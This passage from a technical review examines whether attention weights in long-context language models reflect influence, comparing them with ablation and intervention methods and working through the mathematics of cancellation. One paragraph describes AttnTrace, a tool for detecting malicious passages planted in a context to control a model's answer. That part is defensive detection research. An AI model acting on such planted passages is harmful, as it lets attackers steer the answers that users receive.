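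Averaging the weights over all heads did poorly, especially in Phi-3.5-mini. The AT2 method instead learns a coefficient for each head from 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each. It matched methods that run many new ablations for every answer, and took less than half the time of a single run of the model. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

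Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but the coefficients that extract it come from about 64,000 ablation runs. The tests also used news articles and sets of search results, which are far shorter than a million tokens, so they don't show whether the same coefficients would work at that length. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images, using every head's attention to predict what would happen if the model couldn't see a region.

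*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find malicious passages planted in a long context to control the answer. When several passages lead the model to the same answer, it splits its attention among them and each gets less. AttnTrace therefore repeatedly samples part of the context, measures attention there and averages the results. It also counts only the highest-weight tokens in each passage. On HotpotQA, 95% of the passages it flagged were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious ones. TracLLM, which relies on ablations, reached 80% on both measures and took more than ten times as long.

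This doesn't show that attention measures influence better than ablation does, because the test scores methods on finding the planted passages. If two planted passages independently produce the same answer, removing either one may not change the output, so ablation can miss both.

The reverse experiment is to increase attention and see whether behaviour changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. At the largest bonus, 2, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not predict text any better, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to get worse. The effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out.

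The null results are weak evidence that attention doesn't matter. A bonus of 2 makes a token's weight 7.4 times as large relative to tokens without it. But if the boosted tokens already held about 80% of the weight in a single head, their total would rise by only 16–24%, because little weight would be left to redirect. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in weight only for tokens five places back, but looked for changes in behaviour at 40 to 90 places. The texts had at most 512 tokens. Boosting attention to a steering prefix did change the output in the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier.

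### How a long context changes the comparison

In a long context, a token with a small weight can stand out in the output if the contributions of the other tokens cancel. Suppose each of n background tokens has a weight of 1/n and a value vector of length 1, and the vectors' directions are unrelated. The squared lengths of their contributions then add up to n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so their combined contribution has a length of about 1/√n. For a million tokens, that is 0.001.

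A single token with a weight of 0.001 and a value vector of the same length therefore contributes as much to the output as the entire background, even though the background has 99.9% of the weight. This weight is a thousand times the even share. A smaller weight may be enough if a later layer reads only the target's direction, because with 64 entries per value vector, the background's typical size along any one direction is only 0.000125.

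The result changes if the background values point partly the same way. If the average cosine between two of them is ρ, the background's length is

√[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

The first term comes from the squared weights and the second from pairs of different tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues use the same split in their bound on how many tokens a head can separate. Only the first term vanishes as n grows.

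| Average cosine between background values | Background's length, 1,000 tokens | Background's length, 1,000,000 tokens | Weight needed to match it at 1,000,000 | Multiple of an even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 91,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 333,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

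At a million tokens, an average cosine of 0.000001 doubles the background's squared length, so the first row would apply to real value vectors only if their average cosine were almost exactly zero. The repeated-token texts that Kiya and colleagues used fall under the last row. Every token in them has the same value vector, so the output keeps its full size however widely the head spreads its weight.

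Uneven weights also reduce cancellation. The sum of the squared weights then replaces the term 1/n, and this sum is 1 divided by the effective number of tokens. In the Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 2, a million tokens have an effective number of about 18,000, so even unrelated values leave a background of length 0.0074.

BlockSearch is closer to the case of shared directions. Its layer-19 output kept most of its size as the correct document's share vanished. If the values were unrelated, the part of the output that comes from everything except the correct document would roughly halve between 2,500 and 10,000 documents. Gollapudi and colleagues measured a drop only from 33.6 to 29.9. Concentrating on a few wrong documents would also prevent cancellation, but the outputs were similar across questions, which makes that unlikely.

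A shared background can be less harmful than its size suggests if it is nearly the same for every question, because later layers could learn to treat it as a fixed offset and respond only to what varies. But a model trained without such a background won't have learned to do this. Normalisation also shrinks the target's part of the vector along with the rest.

### What can an analyst claim?

Attention weights alone show only one step of the computation, namely what share of its weighted average a particular head took from a certain position. Using them to choose which passages to test also takes little compute.

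Value-weighted contributions support a stronger claim, about what made up the head's output. Token i contributes aᵢuᵢ to the output y, and its share is aᵢ(uᵢ·y)/(y·y). The shares add up to one, and a negative share means the token's contribution points against the total. They reveal when a sink has a large weight but contributes little because its value vector is tiny. But the shares still describe positions, and they don't show whether later layers used the output.

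Researchers can show what influenced the answer only by intervening, and their result applies only to the change they made. Hiding a sentence from every head tests all the routes through which it could act, while blocking one head's attention to it tests a single route. If hiding the sentence changes the answer but blocking that head's attention doesn't, the sentence mattered, but the weight in that head wasn't necessary for its effect.

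Removing one passage at a time can miss influence entirely. Suppose a fact appears twice, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if the context contains at least one copy and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing one copy has no effect, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Such repetition is more likely in a longer context, so analysts need to remove groups of related passages as well as single ones.

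Testing every token separately is also impractical, since a million tokens would require a million additional runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the single-token effects together by partly hiding many tokens at random. The number of runs depends on the allowed error, not on the number of tokens. For an error of 0.01, the number of runs is a few hundred times an unspecified constant, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The error guarantee assumes that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink quickly as the groups grow. The evidence that real models behave this way comes from a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B.

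Even accurate estimates of single-token effects can miss a large joint effect. If each of a million tokens raised the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by 0.000005, an estimate with an error of 0.01 couldn't distinguish any of those effects from zero. If the effects add, the million tokens together would make the answer about 148 times as likely.

The cancellation formula shows roughly how many tokens with negligible weights can together match the background. If k tokens each have an even share of the attention and their values all point the same way, their combined contribution has length k/n. An unrelated background has length 1/√n, so the two are equal when k = √n. In a context of a million tokens, that is a thousand tokens, or 0.1% of the text. If the background values have an average cosine of 0.01, it takes about 91,000 tokens.

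Whether the many small weights matter depends on the task. In the ProxyAttn experiments, Llama-3.1-8B performed almost as well when it skipped the blocks with the least weight. BlockSearch, by contrast, became far more accurate when its later layers could attend only to a shortlist of documents, although hiding any single document outside the shortlist would probably have made no measurable difference.
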